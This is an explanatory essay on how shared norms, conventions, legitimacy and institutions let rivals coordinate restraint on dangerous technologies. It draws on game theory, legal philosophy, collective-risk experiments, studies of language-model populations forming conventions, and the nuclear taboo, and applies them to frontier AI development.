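# How shared norms and institutions enable coordination on dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to AI

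## How shared beliefs, norms and legal fictions let strangers cooperate

Most cooperation in a modern society is between people who have never met. A shopkeeper takes a banknote from a stranger, a driver trusts oncoming traffic to stay on its side, and a soldier obeys an officer who took command the week before. These arrangements depend on what people expect others to do, and on how they expect others to treat anyone who does otherwise. Social scientists distinguish between conventions, norms and institutions. A convention is a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to. A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act, and breaking it draws disapproval or punishment. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a treaty body or a company, that guides what people expect of each other.

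Dangerous technologies strain this kind of cooperation. Since 1945, governments, scientists and companies have tried to restrain nuclear weapons, some kinds of biological experiment and, in recent years, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No world government can enforce these limits, and anyone who holds back has a rival who may not. The parties need someone to set the rule, a way to check whether others follow it (called verification in arms control), and a way to penalize violations.

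### Two developers

Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful and risky AI system. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to hold back and take the time that safety work needs. Their payoffs reflect everything each company cares about, including its share of the danger. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

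If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3.

Neither company wants to cheat here. A company that feels sure of its rival's restraint does best by matching it, for 4 against 3. But a company with no idea what its rival will do, which puts the chance at one half, expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. It races, its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a coordination game: a situation with several stable outcomes, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. (This particular kind goes by the name of stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for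 a hare apiece.)

Suppose the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to market takes most of the customers. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at every possible value of p. Even a company certain that its rival will hold back would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. A fine of 2 on the lone racer brings its payoff back to 3 and restores the first game.

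| What the companies do | First game | Lone racer gets 5 | Lone racer gets 5, pays a fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 3 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

The fine makes restraint sensible only for a company that is already fairly confident in its rival, because p must still exceed two-thirds. A larger fine lowers this threshold. With a fine of F, holding back is the better choice once p exceeds 2/(1 + F), so the threshold is one half for a fine of 3, while a fine of 1 achieves nothing because p cannot exceed 1.

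Someone also has to be willing to impose the fine. Catching a racer takes effort, and a racer with a payoff of 5 can threaten or bribe the enforcer. If an inspector does the work, the inspector chooses how diligent to be, so somebody has to reward or punish that choice. A supervisor could do this, but the supervisor would need the same incentives. The chain has to end in people who have nobody above them and enforce the rule because of what they expect from one another.

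### Conventions and common knowledge

In the first version of the game, the companies need only confidence in one another, not a fine. People often find such confidence. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gave the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other, though neither has promised anything.

People can settle on one of several acceptable outcomes without communicating if it stands out to them all. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking a group of people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City on a given day, with no way to get in touch. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth has no special merit as a meeting place, but each person could guess that it would stand out to the other.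 The respondents came from around New Haven, whose trains run into Grand Central, so their shared history helped them agree. People from elsewhere might have chosen the Empire State Building.

The philosopher David Lewis turned these ideas into a definition in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regular way of behaving is a convention in a group when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The telephone exchange in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, once cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if neither did, they stayed disconnected. A convention soon developed that the original caller rang back, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well.

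Lewis added the condition that all of this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The game shows why this matters. Suppose both companies are willing to hold back, and a go-between privately tells each that the other is willing. Company A now knows that B is willing, but not whether B has heard the same about A. If B has not, B may race out of caution, in which case A had better race too. A second round of private messages would remove that doubt but leave a new one about whether those messages were received. A single announcement with both companies in the room removes the doubt at every level, because each sees the other hear it. This is part of the reason governments hold treaty ceremonies in front of cameras when they could exchange signed papers by courier.

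None of this is enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that expects its rivals to hold back gains by racing. A convention of restraint therefore collapses as soon as anyone thinks it through. Something has to change the payoffs, which raises the puzzle of the fine again.

### Who makes the enforcers enforce?

Hume observed in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion." A sultan might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he still had to lead his own guards through what they believed. Some of that opinion concerns interest (the guards expect pay) and some concerns right (they think the throne is his). We can add that much of it concerns the other guards. A guard who wants to desert stays at his post if he expects the rest to stay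 and arrest him.

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued that law has a similar foundation. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished primary rules, which tell people what to do, from secondary rules, which tell them how to make, change and apply the primary ones. Without secondary rules, a community's rules can change only as slowly as its customs do. A developed legal system rests on what Hart called the rule of recognition, the test officials use to identify what counts as law. In Britain, the rule is roughly that whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law. This rule exists because judges and officials use it, expect one another to use it, and criticise colleagues who depart from it, not because a higher statute makes it valid. Ordinary citizens may obey the law out of habit or fear, but the legal system would cease to exist if officials stopped sharing this practice.

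The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a law changes what people do by changing what they expect of one another. Conventional economics instead treats a law as a change in costs and benefits. In Basu's example, an entrepreneur will open a coal mine if the revenue exceeds the cost, and a law against mining deters the entrepreneur by adding an expected fine to the cost. Basu objects that this account doesn't explain why anyone would impose the fine. Police officers and judges have choices and interests of their own, and a new statute leaves open every action that was open to them before. Odorović (2020), reviewing the book, describes the puzzle as how "ink on the paper" changes behavior. Basu's answer is that the statute is a focal point, something people use to coordinate their expectations. An officer fines the miner because she expects trouble from her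 superiors if she doesn't, and they would make trouble because they expect it from others.

This view helps explain why some laws have no effect. India runs a public distribution system meant to bring cheap grain to the poor, but according to figures that Basu cites, 54 percent of the grain went astray in 2004–05 and about 44 percent still did three years later. Rules existed, but too few of the people handling the grain expected anyone to act on them. The view is less useful for predicting which laws will work. A law can sustain only self-enforcing behaviour, which rules out a good deal, but some laws that pass this test become focal while others are ignored, and beliefs alone do not explain the difference. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* offers a partial explanation. People often settle on an outcome because it seems just, so a sense of justice can steer even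 selfish players when several outcomes are stable. Myerson sees political institutions themselves as focal solutions to a more fundamental game.

Focal points explain how enforcers might agree on whom to punish, but not why anyone would accept a loss to do it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) criticize most writing on law for assuming either a government strong enough to punish or citizens who like to obey. Their model assumes neither. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can sometimes gain by cutting corners at the expense of one of them. A boycott by that buyer alone would hurt the seller too little to deter this. A boycott by both would deter it, but the second buyer has lost nothing and does not care about the first. The two buyers also have private and differing ideas of what counts as shoddy work, which makes the problem harder.

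Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable but has no power to punish anyone. A merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court could do this. Once the institution exists, the second buyer has a selfish reason to join the boycott. If she stayed out, the other buyer would conclude that she no longer found the scheme worthwhile and that joint punishment was over, and she would lose its protection the next time the seller cheated her. For that reasoning to work, the classifications have to be general and stable, so that she can count on them to cover her own future complaints, and the institution has to be open to arguments from people whose circumstances are new. Lawyers associate these virtues with the rule of law, and here they follow from the need to keep a boycott going.

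Applied to the two developers, the model suggests that a government need not impose the fine. Customers, suppliers and rival firms could penalize a racer by refusing to deal with it, if a body they all listened to had publicly defined racing. The same applies to states, which have no world police to enforce their agreements. However, the result depends heavily on there being only two buyers, which makes each indispensable to the boycott. Among a thousand, one buyer could quietly skip the boycott without anyone concluding that it had collapsed. The model also shows only that such an order can persist once it exists, and Hadfield and Weingast say they do not yet know how to build one where it is missing.

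### Citizens who can check a ruler only together

Fines are hardest to enforce against whoever commands the police. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated respect for rights as a coordination problem among citizens and asked when it would be in a ruler's own interest to stay within limits. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, gave a numerical version of this coordination game, which is easier to follow.

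A ruler governs two citizens, A and B. He can leave both alone or seize wealth from one or both. Each seizure takes 6 from its victim but gives the ruler only 3, because half is wasted. The citizens then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resisting costs a citizen 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both resist.

If the ruler robs both A and B, they are in the same position as the two developers in their first game, where each wants to resist with the other but not alone. A cleverer ruler robs A and gives 1 of the 3 units to B. B now gains by keeping quiet, and A can see this, so A submits too. If the game is played once by people who care only about their own payoffs, it has three stable outcomes. In one the ruler robs both citizens, and in the other two he robs one and pays off the other. Respecting everyone's rights would give the three the most total wealth, but it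 is not a stable outcome.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that each citizen resists any seizure, whoever the victim, as long as the other has always done the same, and that a single failure leaves both open to robbery from then on. If B is offered the bribe, resisting costs B 2 today, the forgone bribe of 1 plus the effort of 1. Keeping quiet costs B 6 in every later round. Resistance therefore pays if B gives the next round more than a quarter of the weight of the present one, which requires only a little foresight. The ruler expects resistance and leaves both citizens alone, so they never have to resist, and to an onlooker the ruler would seem simply to respect the law.

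B has to know, though, that a wrong has occurred and that A sees it the same way. A constitution draws lines that both citizens will recognise when they are crossed, which gives them a focal point for joint resistance. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a durable constitution also lowers the stakes of politics, so that both ordinary citizens and powerful elites can tolerate losing. Such constitutions seem to be rare. The American one has lasted more than two centuries, but Jacobi and colleagues note that most national constitutions last less than two decades.

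Weingast's happy outcome is only one of those that repetition allows. The ruler can also rob A permanently and pay B to go along with it, and that arrangement is stable too. Cason and Mui also point out that a ruler can remember which beneficiaries resisted and make it his policy to turn on them. B then risks becoming the next victim by standing up for A, without knowing whether A would return the favour. When they ran the game in a laboratory, the leaders did follow this policy. Divide-and-conquer remained common under repetition alone but fell substantially once the two citizens could privately signal their intentions to each other. A government that breaks an arms agreement can use the same strategy against the other signatories, offering one a trade deal and threatening another.

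### Institutional facts, legal persons and fictions

People depend on rulers and constitutions for their safety, yet a king's authority is not a physical property of the king. The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), distinguished brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from institutional facts, which are true only because people collectively accept them. He expressed institutional facts as "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of paper from a particular printing works (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The status Y carries powers and duties that X's physical properties could not confer. Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left, too low to block anyone, but the stones still keep outsiders out because people on both sides treat them as a boundary.

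Searle's "counts as" rules can build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts in some settings as a promise, and the promise counts in others as a contract. People can accept such rules, in Searle's sense, without approving of them; a prisoner who detests the court may still plan his life around his prison sentence. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have since argued that facts of this sort are conventions described in another way. On their view, saying that a line of stones counts as a border is short for saying that each side stays behind it because it expects the other side to do so.

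Companies do not fit the formula easily. A banknote is a piece of paper that counts as money, but it is hard to say what object counts as a company. It can't be the factory, which the company could sell, or the shareholders, who change as shares are traded. Barry Smith, another philosopher, pressed this objection, and Searle conceded the point in *Making the Social World* (2010). He accepted that people can declare an entity into existence without any underlying object, under rules that others accept. The declaration creates powers and duties among actual people.

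A legal person is an entity, such as a company or a state, that the law treats as able to own property, make promises, sue and be sued. Lawyers have worked with such entities for centuries. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called someone who speaks for himself a natural person and someone who speaks for another an artificial one. He wrote that even a hospital or a bridge could be a person in this way if it had an overseer with authority to act for it. He also argued that a crowd becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents all of its members, and he based his account of the state on that idea.

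The English case *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897) shows how far courts will take this. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had turned his business into a company with 20,007 shares. His wife and children held one each, and he held the rest. When the company failed, its creditors wanted Salomon to pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled that he didn't have to, because he and the company were different persons and the debts belonged to the company. Strangers gain a lot from this separation between an organization and the people behind it. A bank can lend to a company without knowing its shareholders, and a treaty still binds a state after the ministers who signed it have died.

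A legal person is easily confused with a legal fiction, which is a false statement that the law treats as true because doing so is useful. For centuries, a creditor who wanted the Court of King's Bench to hear a debt case, which lay outside its normal business, would allege that the debtor had committed a trespass in Middlesex. Everyone in court knew there had been no trespass, but the judges did not let the debtor say so. The statement that a company owns a warehouse is not a fiction, because ownership is a legal status and the company has it if the law assigns it to the company. A court would be using a fiction if it called the company a human being.

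The distinction bears on a very popular account of human history, Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* (published in English in 2014). Harari, a historian, argued that gossip and personal acquaintance can hold together a group of about 150 people, and that humans outgrew this limit by learning to believe in shared fictions. His examples include gods, nations, money, human rights and the carmaker Peugeot. He writes that Peugeot would survive an accident that killed all its employees and wrecked all its factories, but that a judge could order the company dissolved without affecting any of its cars or workers.

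This describes quite well how companies exist, but the word "fiction" is misleading. Believing that a twenty-dollar bill is money is not a mistake like believing that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, since any shop will accept the bill. Money and states are institutional facts, true because people accept them, and nobody has to be deceived for them to work. A shareholder who reads *Sapiens* and decides that Peugeot is a story still receives the dividend. Harari does distinguish these "imagined" realities from lies and says that they exist in the network of many people's minds, so the disagreement is partly about wording. But calling a treaty a fiction suggests that a government could escape it by seeing through it, when the government would still face everyone else's expectations. The causal claim is shakier. Belief in actual myths may well have helped large groups form, but there is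 little evidence about what people believed tens of thousands of years ago. In the two developers' game, a well-founded belief about how the other company will act raises p above two-thirds without any need for a myth.

### The right to decide

An office can exist in Searle's sense, because everyone accepts it, and its holder may still have no right to give orders. Legitimacy has two meanings here. An authority has descriptive legitimacy if people believe it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever people believe.

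The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard descriptive account of legitimacy in *Economy and Society* (1922). He observed that every system of rule tries to foster a belief in its own legitimacy, because obedience based only on fear or advantage is unreliable. Hume had called this belief "opinion of right", and Weber classified it by its grounds. People may obey because things have always been done that way (tradition), because they see extraordinary qualities in a leader (charisma), or because the order came from the proper office by the proper procedure. Weber described these beliefs without judging whether they were correct.

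Many philosophers begin with Joseph Raz when discussing authority in the normative sense. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that an authority should serve the people it directs. It normally has a legitimate claim on them if they would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. When two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, for example, the arbitrator should base the decision on the reasons that apply to them, and they should then act on it without weighing those reasons again, since otherwise there was no point in asking. Coordination is among the clearest cases, because a body that picks one workable rule lets everyone do what they had reason to do but could not manage separately. Expertise can also justify authority on this account, so a biologist with a sound view of how to contain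 a pathogen might have authority over laboratory workers who would otherwise guess.

Stephen Darwall and others have replied that giving good guidance does not by itself give someone a right to command. If an expert would manage my savings better than I do, I have a reason to take the advice, but the expert would still wrong me by giving me orders. Raz's main test also does not require that the people under an authority had any say in setting it up. That omission is hard to overlook when a few scientists or executives make decisions that put millions at risk.

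International bodies issue rules to states but have no electorate, which makes their right to rule especially hard to justify. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a standard for judging whether bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the United Nations Security Council have this right. They define it as meaning that officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that those subject to the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on the merits of each rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a silly one.

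Buchanan and Keohane's case for such a standard resembles the thinking of Schelling, whom they cite. Governments may all agree that they need an institution for trade, or for weapons, and still prefer different ones. If each supports only the institution it considers most just, none will be established. A standard of legitimacy that requires less than full justice, and that people with different moral views can share, lets them converge on an acceptable institution.

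Buchanan and Keohane reject three obvious standards for the legitimacy of international institutions. The consent of states fails because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better standard, but a small democracy has little real choice about joining the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Voters are also very far removed from international officials, and people outside the democracies have no say. Global democracy fails because there is no global public and no structure through which one could vote. Buchanan and Keohane still presume an institution to be illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

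They add three tests of substance to this. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, and in particular must not violate the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must bring benefits that its feasible alternatives would not. And it must have integrity, meaning that its conduct broadly matches the procedures and goals it professes. Because people disagree about what such institutions are for, Buchanan and Keohane also require that outsiders be able to get reliable information about what an institution does and to contest its aims, so that these can change. Keohane later adapted the standard to places with neither a strong government nor a real democratic public.

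The scheme fits dangerous technologies imperfectly. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an autocracy's consent may confer no legitimacy, but an agreement may be worthless without that consent. A nuclear treaty open only to democracies, for example, would have left out the Soviet Union. The demand for openness is also a problem, because the details outsiders would need to judge a weapons inspectorate or a laboratory rule are sometimes the same details that would help someone build the weapon.

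## Experiments on groups that must cooperate to avoid a disaster

Economists and psychologists can test whether real people behave like the two imaginary developers, at least when only tens of euros are at stake. Many use a game in which group members pay into a common fund and risk losing their savings if the fund misses a target.

Manfred Milinski, an evolutionary biologist, and his colleagues introduced this game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). In each group, six students started with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start, which was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the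 last ten.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent. Players did respond to the danger, as five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent risk, compared with one in ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. But half of the groups failed even when paying was clearly worthwhile.

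Milinski's players could not talk to one another, but talking seems to help groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three poor players pay the maximum in the opening rounds while three rich players paid nothing. When players could choose their own payments, the rich still paid much less than the poor. Groups did far better when players could announce how much they planned to give, because the rich could then signal that they would make up the difference.

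### Why a known threshold helps

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, also let players announce a target for the group and a pledge for themselves before anyone contributed, though neither was binding. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player had 20 poker chips to keep or give to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to give, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each of the ten players.

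So far this is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its giver 10 cents and returns 50 cents to the group, but the giver gets back only 5 of those cents, so a selfish player gives nothing.

The game changes if a disaster costs every player €15 unless the group gives 150 chips. If the other nine players give 15 chips each, they reach 135, and the tenth player's choice determines whether the group reaches 150. Giving nothing instead of 15 chips saves that player €6 but forfeits 75 cents of the project's returns and brings on the €15 loss, leaving the player €9.75 worse off. If nobody else gives anything, one player's 20 chips cannot prevent the disaster, so the best choice is to give nothing too. The game is now a coordination game, because everyone giving 15 chips and everyone giving nothing are both stable outcomes, and everyone prefers the first. The threshold changes the players' incentives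 as the fine did for the two developers, but it needs no enforcer because the disaster itself is the penalty.

Suppose instead that the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with all values equally likely. Each chip beyond the first 100 then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the usual 5 cents added, the chip is worth 20 cents to its giver and €2 to the group. The group would do best to give all 200 chips, but an expensive chip costs €1, so every player would rather keep it. Without the expensive chips, the group can reach only 100, where disaster is still certain. Since the cheap chips alone don't reduce the risk, selfish players keep those as well, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

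The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and the other two failed because one person in each gave far less than promised. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When they did not know the threshold, no group gave enough to be sure of avoiding the disaster. Nine of the ten gave too little to affect the odds, and the tenth cut the chance of disaster to 93 percent. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups lowered the chance of disaster somewhat, the best of them to 80 percent, but disaster struck all three.

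Uncertainty also changed how people used promises. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets on average than groups that did (166 chips versus 152), but then gave about half as much. Their members told the experimenters that they had used proposals and pledges to get the others to give.

### How much uncertainty is too much

The same arithmetic shows how precisely a group must know the threshold. If the possible thresholds cover a range R chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its giver. That covers the €1 cost of an expensive chip only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In general, the widest range at which the game is still a coordination game is X/(c − b), where X is the loss each player suffers in a disaster, c is the cost of the last unit of restraint and b is the ordinary benefit of that unit to the player who supplies it.

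*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Where the threshold could lie | Value to the giver of one more chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
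| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping, while every group in the 140-to-160 condition met with disaster. (The results for the exact threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a replication.)

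These students played for money only once, whereas governments and companies watch what their rivals do and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a ten-round version with 240 people from an Australian university, in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Midway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

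Hurlstone and colleagues found that nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew the threshold, but only three of ten did when they did not. Four did so after the vaguer warning and seven after the more precise one. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be chance, although contributions were significantly higher after the precise warning than without a warning. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety.

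Cooperation under uncertainty held up better here than in Magdeburg. Self-interest alone should have led the groups facing uncertainty to raise about $11, but they raised $101. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people give more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

### When nobody knows which capability is dangerous

Frontier AI seems to belong near the bottom of the table. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would be catastrophic, how close they are, and whether the danger has a sharp threshold. A company deciding whether to train a slightly more capable model sees a small increase in a risk everyone shares and a gain that is mostly its own. Its executives can sincerely want to avoid the disaster, say so in public and still go ahead, much as the Magdeburg students did.

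Those students knew the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues, in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), point out that earlier experiments gave players a known probability for each possible threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities for AI. The evidence is mixed on whether groups do worse when they do not know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) cites some experiments in which they did and others that found no significant difference.

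The formula for the dividing line is more encouraging, because groups can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the loss is larger. If the disaster cost each student €150 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to about 158, and the students would still face a coordination game even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Someone who believes that crossing the AI threshold would kill everyone, including them, should hold back even when very uncertain where it lies. Uncertainty undermines restraint among people who expect a moderate loss or expect others to bear most of it, such as shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested.

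Better tests of what models can do would narrow the range, but the experiments suggest that a modest improvement might make no difference. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that an early signal may come too late to act on. They look instead to penalties that people design. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, members restrict trade with countries that stay out, so a country that expects the others to join does better by joining too. AI developers or governments could similarly agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but it could serve as a focal point if someone were willing to penalize those who exceeded it.

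### How a minority overturns a convention

When people keep to a limit because others do, it can also break down if enough of them stop. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many that takes in a simple case. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired players at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both players to name it. Players earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and did not know the group's size, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

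The experimenters then added confederates who used the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. When confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end, but when they made up 25 percent or more, at least 72 percent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome.

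A rough calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that players remember their last 12 partners, which is close to what these players seem to have done, and switch once at least half of those partners have used the new name. If 15 percent of the group always uses the new name, any set of 12 partners has about a 1 in 200 chance of including enough of them to make a player switch. At 25 percent, the chance is about 1 in 20. Each player who switches then uses the new name with others, which makes them more likely to switch too.

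Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 percent figure is not universal, and that people are often more attached to real conventions than to the name of a face. A player in the naming game also had nothing to gain by breaking the convention, unlike a developer tempted to race alone. The naming groups kept their conventions despite a handful of dissenters, while a single defector was enough to cause the failure of each of the two Magdeburg groups that failed at a known threshold.

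### Conventions among AI models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had large language models play the naming game. A typical population was 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each copy could consult its last five interactions, and the instructions did not mention a wider population. All four models tested reached a shared convention, as did larger populations of up to 200 copies.

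The populations also showed preferences that single copies lacked. Offered only Q and M, a copy with no history chose each about equally often, but populations settled on M more often than on Q. For one model, the experimenters traced this to how copies responded to failure. A copy that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, but a copy that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Such asymmetries add up over many interactions, so a developer who tests one copy at a time could miss their effect.

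The share of committed copies needed to overturn a convention also varied widely. It was as low as 2 percent, or one copy in a population of 48, for one version of Meta's Llama model and as high as 67 percent for another. Populations of a third version abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed copies.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models worked anything out. Research on coordination games is probably in the training data, so the models may be repeating its findings. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

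Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all responded as if they were facing a single partner. If each copy had followed the textbook advice to stick with its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. A minority also could not have overturned the consensus if the models were reciting a known result, since the textbook move after consensus is to keep using the same letter.

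The reply is a good answer to the idea that the models followed a script, but it doesn't rule out that training shaped how they respond to success and failure. If the models learned their behavior from studies of humans, the experiment is weak evidence about human societies. That would not weaken it as evidence about AI agents, because agents in use will have had similar training. The larger problem is that the experiment is narrow. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, each population contained copies of only one of them, and the conventions were letters of the alphabet.

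### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg defend their use of students as normal practice, since 19 of the 20 comparable studies they list did the same. They tested each player's understanding before the game and ran five practice rounds, so confusion is unlikely to explain the collapse. They also left climate change out of the instructions to avoid biasing the players, and argue that the results therefore apply to any dangerous threshold, including those for space debris and antibiotic resistance. But we still don't know from this whether an official who answers to a government acts like a student with €11 to spend. They add that countries' climate pledges fell short of their agreed target, which is consistent with the game's results, but ordinary domestic politics would also lead us to expect a shortfall.

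In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers play a game in groups of four. Each group shared a stock of 50 fish, and its members could talk to one another. In some groups, a climate event might strike, after which the stock would barely recover if it fell below 28 fish. The fishers caught less when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know the odds of the event. Rocha and colleagues present this as evidence against the earlier findings, but the fishers always knew that the threshold was 28 and were unsure only whether it would apply. The Magdeburg students also cooperated well when they knew the threshold but not how bad the disaster would be.

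Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups grow and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game. Frontier AI looks easier than the climate in terms of group size, because there are about as many leading developers as players in one laboratory group, while a climate treaty has nearly 200 parties. Communication may also help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players who could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects got better results, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders ignored the messages.

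Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, made the game slightly more like diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies came to dominate. A player using one gives less than a fair share and relies on the others to make up the difference because they would lose too much if the group failed.

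## The norm against using nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though no authority above governments can enforce this restraint. Few people expected it to last. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and by the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them. International law supports the restraint only in part. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about a state fighting for its survival.

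Deterrence is part of the explanation. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has little to gain by striking first, so restraint between two nuclear powers needs little outside enforcement. This accounts well for American and Soviet caution from the late 1950s, when the United States began to be vulnerable to a Soviet counterattack. It explains much less about restraint towards enemies that had no bomb. The United States settled for a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, but neither used nuclear weapons in these wars.

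### Taboo, convention or prudence

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm is the missing part of the explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. She defines the taboo as the belief that using them is wrong, as distinct from the fact of non-use. Some leaders share the belief and rule out a nuclear strike without weighing its consequences. Others don't share it, but they know that voters, allies and their own officials do, and they count the likely outrage as a reason not to strike. In her 2007 book of the same title, Tannenwald says that the taboo is neither the only cause of non-use nor necessarily the main one, but that nobody can explain the whole record without it.

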